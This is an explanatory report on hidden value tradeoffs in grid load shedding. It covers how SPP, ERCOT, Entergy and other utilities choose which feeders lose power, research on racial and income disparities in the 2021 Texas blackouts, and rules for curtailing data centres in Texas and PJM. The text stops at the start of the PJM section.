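# Hidden value tradeoffs in the automated control of power grids and utilities

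## Where do value judgments enter the control of a grid?

Automatic devices, software and human operators together control an electricity grid, and their main task is to keep the supply of power equal to demand. When supply falls short and there is nothing else left to try, operators cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Engineers call this load shedding. There is rarely time to choose those customers on the day, so utility staff mostly make the choice months or years earlier, through the lists, thresholds and cost figures they enter into their control systems. Gas and water companies face a version of the same problem.

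### The evening of 20 July 2026

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) is a nonprofit organisation that coordinates the grid across much of the central United States. According to its *Markets+ Fact Sheet*, SPP owns no power plants and sells no electricity, and it expanded into the west on 1 April 2026. The new area includes parts of Colorado.

By 4:38 p.m. Central time on 20 July, SPP had declared a level 1 energy emergency there. It raised the emergency to level 3, the highest, 29 minutes later, according to *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts* (Montalbano, 2026), a commentary for Colorado's Independence Institute. *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that several power plants had tripped offline without warning during a heat wave. One of them, a 250-megawatt coal plant, failed just as solar output was fading and demand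 was peaking.

Southwest Power Pool's *Current Grid Conditions* (2026) defines level 3 as the point where reserves have fallen below the required minimum and SPP expects to interrupt "firm load" or has already begun to. Firm load is demand with a promise of uninterrupted supply. Platte River Power Authority's *High temperatures, resource outages impacting energy supply* asked customers in Estes Park, Fort Collins, Longmont and Loveland to turn up their thermostats and put off the washing until 9 p.m. SPP warned that it could order rolling blackouts, but it never had to, and it lowered the alert a couple of hours later. The Department of Energy's emergency order, *DOE Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), took effect just before midnight Eastern time. It allowed SPP to call on standby generators as a last resort before cutting firm load, except those that back up hospitals, 911 call centres, water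 works and similar sites.

Had another plant or two failed, some people in the western area would probably have lost power that evening. Who?

SPP would have told each utility how much power to cut, but not which streets to cut off. *Operating SPP through an extreme weather event* (Shaffer, 2021) shows how this worked in SPP's older, eastern area during the freeze of February 2021. A table set each utility's percentage of any cut from the start of December to the end of February. AEP had the largest share, 16.8%, and the utility serving Lincoln, Nebraska, had 1.36%. At the worst point SPP ordered cuts of 2,718 megawatts, about 6.5% of demand, so Lincoln's share would have been roughly 37 megawatts.

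Each utility then chooses where to cut power to shed its share of the megawatts. *Status of our Regional Energy Grid* describes how Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, does this. Software picks a group of circuits that together carry about the required amount, avoiding those that would affect hospitals or police and fire stations. The group stays off for 30 to 60 minutes, and then the software picks another. Customers get no warning. Evergy is in the eastern area, so its customers were not the ones at risk on 20 July, but Fort Collins and its neighbours would have depended on some similar arrangement. The people who designed it would have made most of the decision about who lost power long before the coal plant failed.

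### How a grid stays in balance, and who is in charge

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The grid's frequency shows whether it does. North American generators turn in step to produce a current that alternates at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). If demand exceeds supply, some of the generators' kinetic energy is used to cover the gap, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

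The initial rate at which frequency falls is the shortfall as a fraction of generating capacity, multiplied by 60 hertz and divided by twice the number of seconds for which the machines could deliver full power from momentum alone. With a plausible four seconds of momentum and a sudden shortfall of 10%, frequency starts to drop at 0.75 hertz per second. Once it has fallen by a few hertz, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage. Each disconnection increases the shortfall, and a whole region can lose power as a result. The Colorado General Assembly's *Demand Response*, a brief for legislators, lists damaged equipment and prolonged blackouts among the results. Operators accept the small outage caused by load shedding in order to prevent a very large one.

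Federal rules give the job of balancing to a "balancing authority" and the highest emergency powers to a "reliability coordinator". This section uses "system operator" for both. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) holds both roles in its region, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-37* (2026). The local utility, which owns the wires that reach homes, chooses whom to cut but has no say over whether to cut. When SPP ordered an outage in the territory of SWEPCO, a local utility, in April 2025, SWEPCO had to cut power and keep it off until SPP judged the danger past (Southwest Power Pool, 2025). RTO Insider's *SPP Addresses 3rd Load Shed Since March 31* (2025) reported three such local cuts that spring, affecting 54,000 customers in total.

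Regulators oversee both. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP, 2021) told Oklahoma's utility commission that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards and audits SPP against them, and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards. State commissions oversee most private utilities, while city-owned ones usually answer to a council or local board. NERC requires each balancing authority to keep an emergency plan that provides for load shedding, and requires the reliability coordinator to review it, but SPP is its own reliability coordinator and so reviews its own plan.

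Utilities usually cannot switch off anything smaller than a feeder remotely in an emergency. A feeder is a distribution line that runs from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. NPEC, a member-owned cooperative, carries out its rotating blackouts by opening circuits at the substation. Utilities try to keep feeders that serve critical loads, such as hospitals and water works, off the shedding list, although NPEC warns that even these members have no guarantee of supply. A car wash on the same feeder as a hospital therefore gets the same protection, while someone two streets away who uses a breathing machine at home may lose power because they are on an ordinary feeder.

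Sometimes a grid's wiring determines who loses power. In February 2021 Austin Energy found that it could not switch off the network feeding downtown Austin without serious complications, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding Practices and Considerations Amid Increased Extreme Weather Events*. The utility instead asked downtown businesses to use less power and switched off ordinary feeders elsewhere in the city.

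### Five layers of control

Grid control works in layers that operate on different timescales. Each layer contains a number or list that determines who loses out.

| Layer | Time allowed | What settles who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic relays | Fractions of a second | The frequency level assigned to each feeder |
| Dispatch of power plants | Minutes | Plant costs, and penalty prices for breaking limits |
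| Manual load shedding and rotation | Minutes to hours | Each utility's share, its feeder list, its critical-load list, the length of a turn |
| Restoration | Hours to weeks | The order of repairs and reconnections |
| Reliability planning | Years | The reserve margin |

An under-frequency relay automatically cuts off a feeder when frequency falls below a set level. The American Public Power Association reports that Lincoln's utility has set its relays to drop 10% of its load at each of three levels. A deep enough dip would therefore cut 30% of the city's demand before anyone could respond. Whether and when a household loses power depends on which of the three stages, if any, its feeder belongs to.

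The assignment of feeders to relays also matters in slower emergencies. An older NERC standard, *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, requires manual load shedding to overlap as little as possible with automatic shedding, since a relay cannot shed load from a feeder that is already disconnected. Households on relay feeders therefore tend to escape planned outages, while those on other feeders lose power more often. But in February 2021, Austin Energy exhausted its list of feeders for manual shedding and began disconnecting relay feeders by hand.

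Dispatch is the calculation, repeated every few minutes, that determines which plants run to meet demand at the lowest cost. The software attaches a penalty price to each limit it might have to break, such as the load a line can safely carry, and the relative size of these prices determines which limit it breaks first. The result affects people who live downwind of an old power plant. Under the July order, emissions from the plants that SPP called on did not count towards those plants' rolling-average emissions limits.

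Most of the lists are used in manual load shedding. Once a utility has its share of the cut, it opens enough feeders to meet it, then moves the outage from one group of feeders to the next so that no group is off for long. The length of each group's outage varies widely. CWLP, the city utility of Springfield, Illinois, rotates about every 15 minutes. Lincoln had planned on two hours, but its staff shortened this to one in the middle of the 2021 freeze because of the effect of severe cold on unheated houses.

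During rotating outages, the share of time that a feeder is off equals the size of the cut divided by the total load on feeders that the utility is willing to switch, so exempting some customers increases the time the rest spend without power. If the cut is 20% of demand and 60% of demand is on switchable feeders, each feeder is off a third of the time. If the utility protects more customers and only 40% of demand remains switchable, each is off half the time. If the cut grows as large as the switchable load, rotation stops. RCEC's *Load Shedding*, a notice from a Texas cooperative, warns members that in an extreme emergency the utility may be unable to rotate outages and some of them could be without power for an extended period.

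When restoring power, Lincoln uses the same critical-load list to decide who is reconnected first. For everyone else, a common rule is to start with the repair that reconnects the most people. A Colorado cooperative told North Forty News, in *Power still out in Red Feather and Crystal Lakes*, that its crews were trying to reconnect as many members as possible and were not favouring any district. The rule is sensible, but it leaves people at the end of long rural lines waiting longest. The system operator has less influence over restoration than over a planned cut. After a widespread blackout, many responsibilities pass back to the companies that run the lines and plants, according to the Southwest Power Pool's *Emergency Communications Channels and Procedures* (2025).

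Planning is the slowest layer. SPP requires its utilities to hold a reserve margin, meaning more generating capacity than they expect to need at the year's peak. Southwest Power Pool's *SPP Seasonal Preparedness Plan* (2026) puts the margin at 16% for summer and 36% for winter in 2026, rising to 17% and 38% in 2029. A margin is based on a view of how many hours or days of shortage a year are tolerable (the loss-of-load expectation) and sometimes on an estimate of what an outage costs the people affected (the value of lost load). A higher margin adds to every customer's bill but protects the customers on the shedding list by making evenings like 20 July less frequent.

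### Gas and water

Operators of gas and water networks face the same kind of choice, but with more time. Pipes and tanks store some supply, so in a shortage the pressure falls over hours, and operators can phone large users and ask them to stop. Gas is harder to restore, however, because when pressure fails in a neighbourhood, pilot lights go out and a technician has to visit each building before the supply can safely resume. Gas companies therefore protect homes and cut off factories and power plants first.

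That policy can push the shortage onto the electric grid. Shaffer lists a large switch of gas to residential use among SPP's troubles in February 2021, when only about 35% of its gas-fired capacity was available. The gas supply also fell further because gas equipment lost electricity. In November 2026, NERC warned that pipeline limits could contribute to shortfalls this winter in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

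Water systems need power to run their pumps. In April 2024 the utility Xcel cut off about 55,000 customers in Boulder County, Colorado, as a precaution against wildfire. Although this was not load shedding, it had the same effect on customers. Both substations that served Boulder's wastewater plant lost power, and the plant came within minutes of spilling raw sewage into a creek, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Xcel plans power shutoff in Boulder on Dec 17* (2025). City officials had trouble finding out which parts of the grid were off.

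### What makes a tradeoff hidden

A hidden value tradeoff is a setting that decides who bears a loss and that the people affected have neither seen nor approved. Most settings in a control room don't fit this definition, but the under-frequency relay has one setting that does and one that doesn't.

The frequency at which the first relays trip is a technical setting. If it is too low, generators disconnect before enough load has been shed, and if it is too high, homes lose power over a harmless dip in frequency. Engineers can test a proposed value by simulation, and nearly everyone on the grid has the same interest in their getting it right. Choosing which feeders go into the first stage involves a value judgment. Two feeders that carry the same load give much the same result in the simulation, but one may serve an office park and the other a block of flats for elderly people, so whoever assigns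 the feeders has to choose between them mostly on non-technical grounds.

Many entries mix engineering with value judgments. Southwest Power Pool's *SPP Transmission Severe Loading Mitigation* (2022), which guides operators when lines are dangerously overloaded, treats some cases separately according to whether the affected load reaches 200 megawatts, roughly the peak demand of a city of 100,000 people. The threshold probably began as an engineering figure, but it also separates cities from small towns. Lincoln's critical-load list, which according to its text rests on "best judgment", includes the State Capitol as well as hospitals and dialysis centres.

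Some tradeoffs are also less hidden than others. During the 2021 freeze, a Kansas utility announced that if it had to cut power again, it would turn off as few homes and businesses as possible, and towns only as a last resort. KSCB News carried the notice as *Energy Emergency Alert Scaled Back to Level 2*. Minimising the number of customers cut off favours towns over the countryside. Nobody had voted on this rule, but a farmer could at least read it and object. *Controlled Outage Information*, from Omaha's public utility, OPPD, is similarly open about rotating outages through ten geographic blocks so that no area suffers more than another. It also says that outages have "greater impacts on our elderly neighbors and those in medical need". If so, equal turns for each block will not mean equal harm.

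Utilities have decent reasons to withhold the list of feeders they would cut or spare. A public map of critical feeders would help a saboteur. Evergy does not tell customers in advance who will lose power next because it has very little time to act once SPP asks for a cut, and the size of the cut can change quickly. But these concerns give a utility little reason to withhold the rule that produced the list. It could publish the rule and consult its customers or their elected board about it when the grid is not under strain.

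## Who is switched off first when supply falls short?

Some utilities publish their rules for choosing whom to cut off, and these rules differ considerably. The surrounding procedure is much the same everywhere. The system operator sets the total load to cut, and each utility sheds its share by rotating outages among the feeders it has not exempted. The utility must therefore decide in advance what counts as critical and which ordinary feeders to cut first.

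### Homes first, longest-spared first, least critical first

In *Load shedding*, Powercor tells its customers in the Australian state of Victoria that the first areas to lose power will be mainly residential, in both the city and the country. Major hospitals, water and sewage pumping stations and major public transport lose power last and get it back first. Each outage usually lasts one or two hours.

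There is a case for cutting homes first when the outage lasts an hour on a mild day, because a household goes without television while a factory may lose a batch of product. The case weakens as the outage gets longer and the weather more extreme, because people can then fall ill or die at home.

In South Australia, SA Power Networks explains in *Load shedding* that it sorts customers into groups and first switches off the group that has gone longest without a cut. No group stays off for more than an hour, and the company publishes the current order. The company last had to use this system in 2017.

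The choice between a fixed list and a queue matters most in short emergencies, which end before every group has had a turn. Suppose a utility has ten equal groups and each emergency reaches only two of them. If the utility always starts from the top of the same list, then after five emergencies two groups have had five outages each and the other eight have had none. If it uses a queue, in which groups move to the back after an outage, every group has had one.

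However, a queue shares outages fairly only among the customers in it, and some are exempt. SA Power Networks exempts hospitals and critical infrastructure, but also the central business district and significant businesses such as major shopping centres. Exempting a shopping centre might be justified in a heat wave, because it gives people somewhere cool to go, but it is harder to make that case for a district of offices. At least a public body, the state's Office of the Technical Regulator, draws up the exemptions.

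Entergy, which supplies New Orleans and much of Louisiana, classifies each feeder every year by how much its customers matter to public safety and disconnects the least critical first, according to its *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025). Such a ranking makes sense where feeders differ a lot. Differences among ordinary residential feeders are mostly small, so a strict ranking would cut off the same people first each time for very little gain in safety.

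### Texas, February 2021

All of these rules assume a cut that is small enough to pass around. In Texas in February 2021 it was too big.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of the state. The grid has only limited links to its neighbours, so ERCOT has to deal with a shortage largely on its own. On the evening of Sunday 14 February 2021, in severe cold, demand reached 69,871 megawatts, a winter record. Later that night power plants began to fail in large numbers, mostly because equipment froze. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, gives a minute-by-minute account of what followed.

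Shortly after midnight, ERCOT's reserves fell below its minimum of 2,300 megawatts, and it called on customers it pays to switch off. This delayed involuntary cuts by about an hour. At 1:20 a.m., ERCOT ordered utilities to start cutting firm load, and over the next 40 minutes it increased the amount four times.

| Time on 15 February | New order (MW) | Running total (MW) | Grid frequency (hertz) |
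|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 | 10,500 | Rising; above 60 by 2:02 |

In Texas, many generators have protective relays that disconnect them if frequency stays below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes. Frequency dropped below that level at 1:51 a.m. and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. ERCOT's well-known figure of 4 minutes and 37 seconds is the time that remained. If that time had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running, and the whole grid could have gone down. Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, told Congress that Texans would then have had no power for several days to several weeks (Magness (2021), in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*).

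Utilities made nearly all of the cut themselves, from their lists, rather than through the automatic under-frequency relays on customers' feeders. The relays' first stage drops 5% of load at 59.3 hertz, and frequency fell only to 59.304. A few relays tripped anyway and cut 276 megawatts.

The plants did not come back online in the morning, and by 7 p.m. on Monday the cut had grown to 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT did not tell utilities to reconnect the last of it until just before midnight on Wednesday. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

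### Why the outages stopped rotating

Magness stressed that utilities alone decided which customers to cut, but they had very little choice for much of those three days. Texas utilities have to reserve at least 25% of load for the automatic relays, and they set aside critical feeders in addition to that. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT ordered them to cut between 14% and 28% of load on 15 and 16 February.

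Suppose critical feeders carry another 25% of load, leaving half of the load available for rotation. A 14% cut then keeps each available feeder off 28% of the time, which people can tolerate, but a 28% cut keeps it off 56% of the time. If critical feeders carry 45% of load instead, only 30% is available, and a 28% cut keeps each available feeder off about 93% of the time.

In the 2011 freeze, the city utility Austin Energy had to cut 158 megawatts for six hours. In the 2021 freeze, ERCOT told it to cut more than 700 megawatts for three days. The Austin Monitor reported that Jackie Sargent, the general manager, apologised to a council committee and explained that the utility had no other circuits to rotate to, because switching off any more would have endangered hospitals and public safety facilities. Pio Renteria, a council member, lost power at his East Austin home on the Monday and got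 it back on the Thursday.

The automated system at CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, could not handle a cut of that size, so staff took over by hand. Texas Public Radio's *Winter Storm Outage Maps Show Which San Antonio Areas Lost Power* reported that about 270 of nearly 700 circuits lost power at some point. Some were off for up to two and a half days in total. Reed Williams, who chaired the city's review, concluded that the utility had not spread the outages equally among the circuits it could interrupt.

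When outages rotate, the order of the list normally matters little, because everyone gets a turn. When rotation stops, the order almost entirely determines who goes without power. Households on feeders a utility had already cut stayed cold, while those further down the list kept their heating unless the cuts reached them.

The lists also left out important gas facilities. Gas fuels a large part of the Texas power supply, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. Under state rules, their owners have to apply for critical status, but most of the facilities that the inquiry surveyed did not have it. So utilities cut power to some of the sites supplying gas to power plants.

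The gap in the lists made a bad shortage worse, but the inquiry could not establish by how much. Loss of power accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production during the storm, and weather damage to power lines caused some of the power loss. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58% of the fall. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble with fuel, 60% had suffered outages or reduced output before the first household was cut off.

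That June, Texas enacted Senate Bill 3, which required regulators to map the electricity supply chain and write rules for designating gas sites as critical. Only sites prepared to run in severe weather can qualify. These changes should make the next shortage smaller, but every feeder added to the critical list leaves the outage rotation, so fewer households will share whatever shortage remains.

### Who lost power?

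Photographs from Austin that week showed lit downtown towers beside the dark streets of East Austin, historically the Black and Latino side of the city. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) gives Austin Energy's figures by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February, when the outages were at their worst. Downtown, 8% of customers had no power, compared with between 62% and 77% in two East Austin ZIP codes and 43% citywide.

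The photographs were accurate, but they left out the suburbs. A few areas had outage rates of 89% to 100%, and some of these were wealthy. Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the city as a whole. Downtown kept its power at least partly because Austin Energy could not safely switch off the network that feeds it.

Checking the whole state is harder because the public data are broken down only by county, and a Texas county can hold millions of people. In April 2021 the Rockefeller Foundation published an analysis that used satellite measurements of light at night instead. The analysts counted a spot as blacked out if it was unusually dark during the storm compared with the previous six months. They then matched the results to census block groups, which in Texas usually have fewer than 2,000 residents.

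In the areas with the highest share of minority residents, 47% of people had lost power, against 10% to 11% in predominantly white areas. The method was rough. Snow reflects light, so Texas as a whole looked 35% brighter during the storm than it had in January, and the analysts had to scale the readings back county by county. They warned of false positives, and the correlation between their estimates and utilities' outage counts for each county was only 0.57.

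Shah, Carvallo and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, mapped the outages more carefully. They used 13 months of nightly images as their baseline, threw out cloudy and moonlit readings, and tuned the threshold for "dark" against the county counts. They also checked their results against two independent sources. Their estimates for Austin's ZIP codes correlated at 0.94 with the utility's own numbers. Around Houston, they compared their map with data from more than 10,000 voltage sensors. Nearly nine in ten of the squares they marked as dark did have an outage, but they missed about a quarter of the squares that had one.

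The gap was much smaller with the better method, but some of it remained. About 33% of people in high-minority areas lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. Shah and colleagues estimated that minority areas faced 1.5 to 3 times the risk, depending on the comparison.

Geography explains part of this, because outages were more common in the south and east of the state, where more minority residents live. But when Shah and colleagues accounted for differences between counties, the odds of an outage still rose by about 1% for each percentage point of minority population. At that rate, a block group that is 90% minority has roughly twice the odds of one that is 10% minority.

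Before adjustment, the share of people who lost power was 22% to 24% at every income level. After the researchers adjusted for race and location, the odds of an outage rose by 7.8% for each additional $10,000 of an area's median household income. Well-off areas with mostly minority residents were hit hardest, with a predicted 70% to 80% chance of an outage, compared with 30% to 35% in equally well-off white areas. Race made little difference among poor areas, whereas the Rockefeller Foundation's analysts had found the widest racial gap among the poor.

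*The 2021 Texas Power Crisis* (Flores, McBrien and colleagues, 2023) used hourly outage data for each county rather than satellite data. It also found racial and ethnic disparities in who lost power, but none by socioeconomic status or medical vulnerability. However, county averages can hide large differences within a county, including any between downtown Austin and East Austin.

The evidence conflicts most in Houston. *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (Cheng-Chun Lee and colleagues, 2021) used digital traces and crowdsourced reports from Harris County, which contains the city, and found that both low-income and minority groups had more and longer outages. Shah and colleagues mapped the same county and saw no clear pattern.

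The racial gap appears in both satellite images and utilities' own counts, so it is probably real, though the early ratio of more than four to one now looks much too high. The sources agree less about income. None of this shows that utilities' choices caused the gap. A satellite cannot distinguish a feeder that an operator switched off from one that a fallen branch knocked out, and it passes over only once a night. Shah and colleagues say they measured a correlation, and they suggest that older or worse-maintained lines in some places may account for some of it.

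### Does living near a hospital explain it?

Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that people who keep their power because they share a feeder with a hospital are "essentially freeloading". Utilities cut the feeders without critical loads, and those feeders tend to serve more low-income residents. On this account, the disparity can arise without anyone intending to discriminate, because cities built their hospitals, police stations and water works in some districts and not in others.

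Some evidence supports the premise. The Rockefeller Foundation found that among poor and middle-income block groups, predominantly white ones had over four times as many critical facilities per person as those with more minority residents. Natasha Harper-Madison, a city council member who represents part of East Austin, attributes the lack of such facilities there to the city's history of segregation, which a 1928 ordinance made official.

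But having a critical facility nearby made only a small difference, which suggests that this was not the main cause. The Rockefeller Foundation's analysts found that it cut the odds of an outage by 0% to 6%. Shah and colleagues put the figure at 16%. For a block group with a 25% chance of losing power, a 16% reduction in the odds lowers the chance to about 22%. The racial gap remained after they accounted for nearby facilities.

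However, this test is weaker than it looks. A household is protected if it shares a feeder with a critical facility, but both analyses recorded only whether its block group contained one. Feeders don't follow census boundaries. A block group with a fire station may get its power from three feeders, two of which the utility can cut, while households across the road in the next block group share the fire station's feeder. Some major hospitals have a dedicated feeder, which protects no neighbours. Errors of this kind would make the benefit look smaller than it is. The analyses also ignored the feeders that utilities reserve for automatic relays, which carry at least a quarter of all load in Texas and whose customers also tend to keep their power.

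So the explanation probably holds for some streets but doesn't account for the whole gap. Testing it would require comparing the utilities' feeder maps and shedding lists with census data. Skibell and Lee asked for neighbourhood-level details in San Antonio and Houston, but the utilities declined.

The utilities say they used only engineering criteria. Paul Barham of CPS Energy wrote that the company builds its circuits "without any demographic influence or consideration" and that a customer's economic class has no bearing on load shedding. Oncor, which serves Dallas, attributed the location of its outages to technical factors and denied sparing wealthy neighbourhoods, according to E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*.

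There is no good reason to doubt that utility staff left race and income out of their decisions. But the complaint is mainly about results, and a rule that ignores race can still have very unequal results in a city with a segregated past. CPS Energy could not easily have ruled this out, since Barham also said that the utility does not track outages by census tract. However, the city's review committee looked at the maps and saw no sign that disadvantaged areas as a group had fared worse. Allen Nye, Oncor's chief executive, took a different position from Barham. He told legislators that he had been "concerned about equity from day one" and had instructed executives to handle the outages evenly. If a utility can give that instruction during a blackout, engineering constraints leave it some discretion over who loses power.

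### Ventilators and other equipment at home

People who depend on electrical medical equipment at home are among the people an outage can harm most, and a feeder-level list gives them almost no protection. Powercor warns that during load shedding it is unlikely to be able to keep power on for individual customers, even those on life support. It contacts these customers before its own planned outages, but orders to shed load usually arrive at very short notice. It advises them to have an action plan.

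If a utility put every feeder with a ventilator on the critical list, it would have hardly any feeders left to switch off. Suppose that one household in 500 has someone who depends on such equipment, and that a typical feeder serves 1,500 households. The average feeder then has three such homes. If they are scattered at random, only about 5% of feeders have none. The utility would have to exempt the other 95%, and it could not shed enough load to keep the grid running. A hospital gets protection because it puts hundreds of patients on one line, while the same patients living at home across a city get none.

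Senate Bill 3 requires Texas utilities to tell customers about load shedding and how to apply for critical care status. This information helps customers plan, but a house with that status can still lose power if its feeder is switched off.

Smart meters could in principle solve this, since many of them let a utility disconnect one home at a time. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind the meters could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, when the February emergency would have needed millions. Rhodes and Silverstein both preferred to divide the grid into smaller circuits, so that a utility could keep a hospital on without also supplying thousands of its neighbours, and could rotate the outages more easily among everyone else. Smaller circuits would also help the ventilator user, mostly by making each outage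 shorter. A battery beside the bed would probably help more, and it wouldn't exempt anyone else from the outages.

### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

A utility can also run out of time to use its list. This happened in New Orleans on the Sunday of Memorial Day weekend, when about 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

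The region had enough electricity, but the system operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), could not get it into the city. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), a tornado in March had put a major transmission line out of service, and about half of the area's generation was unavailable. MISO's computer models showed that if one more piece of equipment failed, the remaining lines could overload and cause failures across the region.

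Three days earlier, Entergy had proposed a way to reroute the power, and at 12:56 that afternoon MISO still agreed that it would work. At 4:20 p.m. MISO ordered Entergy to "shed 500 MWs of load in the Slidell and New Orleans areas". Five minutes later it told Entergy that the rerouting would not work.

Entergy's distribution staff, who hold the ranked list of feeders, started cutting at 4:33. They had already pointed out that another company, Cleco, controlled the load in Slidell and that the feeders in their own load-shedding tool added up to less than 500 megawatts. After six minutes they had shed 75 megawatts. The transmission staff, who believed they had 30 minutes from the order, told them to stop and began opening breakers on the high-voltage lines, each of which can supply many feeders. By 4:53 the danger had passed. Entergy had cut 458 megawatts in all, roughly five-sixths of it without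 using the ranked list. All of its customers had power again by 10:41 p.m.

The transmission staff chose lines by how much opening each would relieve the overload, how many megawatts it carried, and whether opening it would cause trouble elsewhere. These criteria are sensible for saving a grid, but none of them depends on who the line serves. A hospital or pumping station at the bottom of Entergy's shedding list had no special protection once the cut moved to the transmission system.

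Some of Entergy's customers have contracts that let the company interrupt their supply if it gives them notice. These customers should lose power first, since they agreed to it. But according to Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025), the company had no time to call on them before it started cutting firm load, so households that had never agreed to interruptions lost power instead.

Entergy argues that its staff acted correctly and would do the same again, and it puts much of the blame on MISO for a late and vague order. Entergy was reviewing its own conduct, so its account should be read with some caution. Entergy is right that MISO could have named the substations where a cut would help. But Entergy was responsible for the shortfall in the load-shedding tool, and Axios reported that the utilities had known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain. That was enough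 time to prepare a list for New Orleans and warn the interruptible customers.

Entergy now plans to call on those customers whenever it forecasts tight conditions. It also plans to work with MISO so that future orders include, where possible, a list of substations and how a cut at each would affect the overload. Distribution staff could then pick individual feeders by their ranking, but they will need a tool that includes enough megawatts of load to do this.

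## Should data centres be cut off before homes?

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, all through one connection. If a home draws 3 kilowatts in severe weather and a typical feeder serves 1,500 homes, switching off a 260-megawatt data centre saves as much power as switching off about 58 feeders, or 87,000 homes. Texas has gone some way towards requiring data centres to be switched off in a shortage. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, tried to go further in 2026, but federal regulators rejected most of its plan.

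A utility's usual shedding list may leave out a large data centre, because the list consists of distribution feeders and the largest users tend to take their power straight from high-voltage lines. Unless the utility has made a separate arrangement, the data centre can keep running while the homes around it take turns without power.

It can also make those turns longer. A rural cooperative might have 300 megawatts of ordinary demand and a new 260-megawatt data centre. If the system operator orders every utility to cut 20% of its load, the cooperative has to cut 112 megawatts. If the data centre stays on, its other customers have to give up 37% of their demand instead of 20%.

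### Texas: Senate Bill 6

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025, applies to new sites with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Before such a site connects, its utility must have a procedure, and any equipment needed, to make the site use less power, or none, during firm load shedding. The requirement covers sites that connect after 31 December 2025, so older data centres keep their existing terms. The Act exempts critical gas facilities, some of which lost power in the February 2021 blackouts, and industrial sites where a loss of power would endanger life.

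This means most new sites will share in a cut, but no one has to switch off every data centre before the first home.

The state's Public Utility Commission has stricter rules for a data centre that shares an existing power plant's grid connection and uses the plant's output directly. The law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes them. The data centre must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, and it isn't paid for doing so. It cannot join the schemes that pay customers to use less in a shortage, and it cannot offer generators elsewhere as a substitute.

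Companies tested these rules in a case about Goodnight Wind, a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. Crusoe Energy Systems, a developer, planned two data centres behind the wind farm's connection: Load One, of 265 megawatts, and Load Two, a 260-megawatt AI data centre in partnership with Google. The commission had already made Load One subject to curtailment. The companies argued that making Load Two subject to it as well would count the wind farm twice, because the law was meant to replace only the generation that the project took off the grid, which was 265.5 megawatts.

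The commission ruled against them on 24 July 2026. Curtailment is not capped at the size of the paired generator, so the two data centres must be able to give up a total of about 525 megawatts.

| | Wind farm at full output | No wind |
|---|---|---|
| Both data centres running | Site takes 259.5 MW from the grid | Site takes 525 MW |
| Only Load One off | Site supplies 5.5 MW to the grid | Site takes 260 MW |
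| Both off | Site supplies 265.5 MW | Site takes nothing |

If only Load One stopped, Load Two would use nearly all of the wind farm's output, and the grid would get almost none of it back. ERCOT also worried more broadly that developers could attach an enormous data centre to a token generator, leaving most of the demand beyond its power to cut off. It had requests to connect more than 233,000 megawatts of large loads, over three times the winter demand record that Texas set in February 2021, though many of those projects will probably never be built.

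Crusoe also objected that a 30-minute shutdown could break servers and lose data. The commission answered that the grid's needs came first, and that the company had chosen to accept this risk in return for a faster connection. But it agreed that ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable". The companies must also apply for a review of the conditions in three to five years. The commission excluded the curtailable load from the calculation of two local cooperatives' load-shedding shares, so their members will avoid the problem in the 37% example above.

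In some emergencies, a data centre that needs 30 minutes to shut down will help only if the system operator calls on it early. In February 2021, frequency in Texas fell below the danger level 31 minutes after ERCOT first ordered utilities to cut firm load. In New Orleans in 2025, the danger had passed 33 minutes after the order. The operator could call on data centres when reserves first run low, which in Texas happened about an hour before the first order. If it calls on them too late, utilities will have to cut feeders anyway and reconnect them as the data centres power down.

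In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection study. The audit collects information about funding, ownership, power and water, but does not change the curtailment rules.

### PJM's plan

PJM's region has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. PJM buys generating capacity in advance through auctions. The auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement, and the previous one fell 6,623 megawatts short. PJM (2026) gave these figures to FERC on 13 August, along with a forecast that peak demand would grow by 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 of that.

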